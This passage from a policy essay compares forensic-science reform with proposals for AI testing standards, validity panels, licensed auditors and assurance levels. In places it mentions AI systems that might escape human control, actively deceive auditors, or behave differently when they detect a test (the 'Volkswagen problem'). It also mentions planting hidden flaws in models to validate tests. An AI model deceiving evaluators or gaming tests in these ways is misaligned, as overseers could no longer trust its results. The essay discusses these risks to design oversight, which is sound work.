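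Companies might refuse to cooperate with a standards body they cannot control. If so, the government should require them to cooperate, since giving them votes in exchange for cooperation would defeat the purpose of making the body independent.

### Who decides whether a test works

A separate panel should decide whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and the committee that wrote the test should not be able to overrule the panel. The national commission proposed something similar for forensic methods in 2016, but nobody adopted it, and OSAC can still list a standard without a finding that the underlying method works. The panel should consist of statisticians, measurement scientists and AI researchers with no stake in the test.

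This would slow things down, and few people are qualified to do it. More seriously, a strict panel might reject all tests without known right answers, such as tests of whether a model would try to escape human control, and leave developers with none to run.

One solution is to require developers to run unvalidated tests and report bad results, but not let them cite good results as evidence of safety. Researchers can also partly validate a test by training a model to have a hidden flaw and checking whether the test finds it, though flaws that arise naturally may be harder to find.

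### Legal force, host and money

Forensic standards changed laboratories' behaviour most reliably when laboratories had to meet them to get something valuable, such as access to the national DNA database. The equivalent for an AI developer is permission to release a model or to use it internally. Fines are weaker, but they can work if they increase with the company's size. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed penalties tied to global annual revenue.

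The law also has to settle what happens when testing runs late. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal, the government's testing centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the centre has enough staff to test on time. If late tests blocked releases instead, an underfunded agency could hold up the industry for no good reason. England's forensic regulator faced the same choice over crime-scene examination and suspended the deadline. An AI law could allow one short extension and give the agency enough money that it rarely needs the extra time.

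A bad standard does more harm when developers are required to follow it, which is a good reason to start by making only the parts least likely to be wrong mandatory. Requiring developers to register the pass mark in advance and publish the number of trials, for example, would do little harm even if the test were poor.

A statute should establish the body and define its mission. Otherwise an official can let it lapse, as happened to the national commission, or change its purpose, as happened to the AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft law that would establish the government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in statute. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the maximum Congress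 provided for 2026, and let the centre charge fees to large developers and auditors. But the Commerce Secretary would still appoint the director. A board with fixed, overlapping terms would be harder for one official to control, though harder to replace if it performed badly.

Charging fees protects the body if a hostile government cuts its budget, but a handful of companies would pay most of the fees and might expect something in return. A mandatory levy set in advance by law reduces that risk but does not remove it.

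### Do early standards lock in bad tests?

The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents software companies, opposed SB 813 partly because it considered AI auditing too immature. It argued that approving auditors now "risks prematurely privileging particular methodologies" and benchmarks. Forensic science offers some support for this worry, since the first edition of the bloodstain validation standard was still current seven years after publication, despite severe criticism.

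But waiting can also let bad tests become standard. Courts came to accept bite mark comparison long before anyone had measured its error rate, and companies that release AI models already tend to report the same few benchmarks, regardless of what those measure. The alliance would rather leave the work to international bodies such as ISO, whose joint AI committee has published more than 20 standards. That would involve more countries and experts, but a committee that takes several years to agree on a cyberattack test will publish it too late.

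It would be better to make standards expire. The rules on blinding, disclosure and sample size could last five years, because the statistics will not change. The networks or questions should lapse after a year unless the validity panel approves them again, because models outgrow them quickly. An earlier version of SB 813 required yearly reviews, but the enacted version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state only to review its criteria "regularly", so an overworked agency could put reviews off for a long time.

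Replacing tests often makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. Evaluators can reduce this problem by running the old and new tests on the same few models before retiring the old one. Developers would also complain, fairly, that the tests keep changing, so they should know the date of each change in advance.

### Amodei's outline for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined five principles for federal legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

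- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or began using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with "roughly employee-like access".
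- A waiting period would delay the use of a much stronger model to improve future models.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The outline is strongest on legal force. It would cover a company's internal use of a model before any sale, and evaluators would no longer need the company's consent, whereas METR needed Anthropic's. Amodei wants any decision to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements.

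As Stanton reports them, though, the principles do not specify who would write the tests, how many trials a test needs or what result would count as an "unacceptable risk". A law based on them would need a standards body almost immediately. Anthropic's June framework, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, went a little further. It called for published standards for evaluators, and for government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend on any one developer.

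Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic's voluntary period is 14 days, so its voluntary steps fall well short of what he thinks necessary. He argues for legislation because a company that waited much longer than its rivals would lose ground to them.

### Licensed verifiers

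Several legislatures have taken up a different idea, in which the government approves private auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its main promoter is Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes the original design, in which the government sets safety goals, IVOs write the technical criteria, and companies can volunteer for certification.

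California adopted a version of this in September 2026. Illinois had already made audits compulsory through a law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

| Law or draft | Must developers have an audit? | Who chooses the methods? | What does the auditor report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | Auditors propose their own when they apply for approval | Its standards and methods, yearly, to the state |
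| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly, for large frontier developers | Auditors, following "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | Compliance and internal controls; the developer publishes a summary |
| Federal draft | Yes, twice a year, for large frontier developers | Licensed auditors, who can lose their licence for using obsolete methods | Audit results, to the federal centre and any state attorney general who asks |

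All three rely on auditors to know which methods work. The Illinois law refers to best practices, but the field has few. California will ask applicants which benchmarks they plan to use, but the Business Software Alliance noted that applicants need not show independent validation of their methods. Forensic science reformers made much the same complaint about examiners. The alliance concluded that California should not approve auditors yet. The state could instead have a validity panel check their methods first.

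The payment rules are another weak point. An IVO in California may take fees from the company it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result, so a strict auditor could still lose next year's contract to a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The standards body could go further by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund. Companies would no longer choose who sees their secrets, so they would need a way to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest.

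SB 813 also carries a risk that forensic standards pose in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A judge or jury might give weight to an audit against a vacuous standard. Under the federal draft, auditors would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. Immunity might attract auditors to a risky new business, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

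A market of private auditors may not be the right arrangement. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier laboratories and suggested that government testers might be faster. With so few customers, losing one could ruin an auditor. But private auditors can pay staff more than most agencies can, and they can keep working if an administration loses interest.

California has time to find out which auditors are competent. The state has until January 2028 to write its criteria, and from January 2029 a companion law bars unregistered auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill that includes a pilot programme for independent verification organizations (IVOs), according to Fathom. A pilot could give several auditors the same model with a planted flaw and check which ones find it, much as Houston's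 laboratory slips mock cases into its examiners' work.

### Assurance levels

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. The paper by Brundage and colleagues proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make clear how much an audit can establish:

| Level | Time | What the auditor can see or do | Feasible? |
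|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Query several versions of one system; limited internal information | Yes |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; internal records; interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any concern | Not yet |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough access to detect active deception | Not yet |

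Audits at the first two levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage calls this the "Volkswagen problem" (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), after the carmaker whose vehicles ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. These categories can be awkward to apply in practice. At Anthropic, for example, METR interviewed staff and saw computing budgets, as a level 2 auditor would, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

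The levels would have helped in forensic science, where people often treated accreditation as proof that a method worked. They also direct attention to the whole company. An auditor who approves a company's best-known model may miss a riskier one used only inside the company, or later changes to tools or safeguards. The paper therefore recommends that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true.

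But a level only describes how closely the auditor looked, and looking closely at a bad test is of little use. A level 2 auditor could spend months confirming that a developer followed its written testing procedure, even if that procedure was flawed. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need meaningful standards and worry about a "checkbox exercise". A standards body could adopt the levels as they are, provided that every audit report gave the validity panel's verdict on each test alongside the level. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, just as forensic examiners had an interest in their own methods.

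### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks co-chairs the President's science council, which reviewed forensic methods in 2016. He called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote him as reasoning that a big laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and auditing, but that testing and auditing do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Andrew Sulner similarly complained that strict training rules for document examiners keep out competitors.

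The usual reply to Sacks's objection is that the rules would not apply to small companies. The Illinois law and the federal draft cover frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and Amodei's June proposal covered models above a computing threshold. For startups, these limits answer most of the objection. It is less clear how the rules would apply when a business customises a large developer's model, so a law should specify when the customised version needs a new test.

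VandeHei and Allen offer a different reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. The two replies are in tension because exempting small developers protects competition but leaves some of that danger unaddressed. The standards body could offer small developers free, publicly funded tests for the worst risks.

Other critics fear that companies will secure rules that are too weak. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race it wanted to slow. Amodei agrees that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. This pattern could mean that companies had captured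 the process, or that legislators were cautious about a new technology.

The companies do not all want the same thing. OpenAI supported SB 813, but the Business Software Alliance, which OpenAI belongs to, opposed it. A large developer's support is therefore poor evidence that a rule is good or that it is self-serving.

A new body can at least make the accusation easier to check than it was in forensic science, where the surviving records were not enough to settle it. It should publish each member's votes and sources of income, every proposal to strengthen or weaken a clause, and the reasons for any refusals. Members may speak less freely as a result, and some companies will send lawyers instead of engineers. The body could let working groups discuss early drafts in private and start the public record when someone proposes a text.
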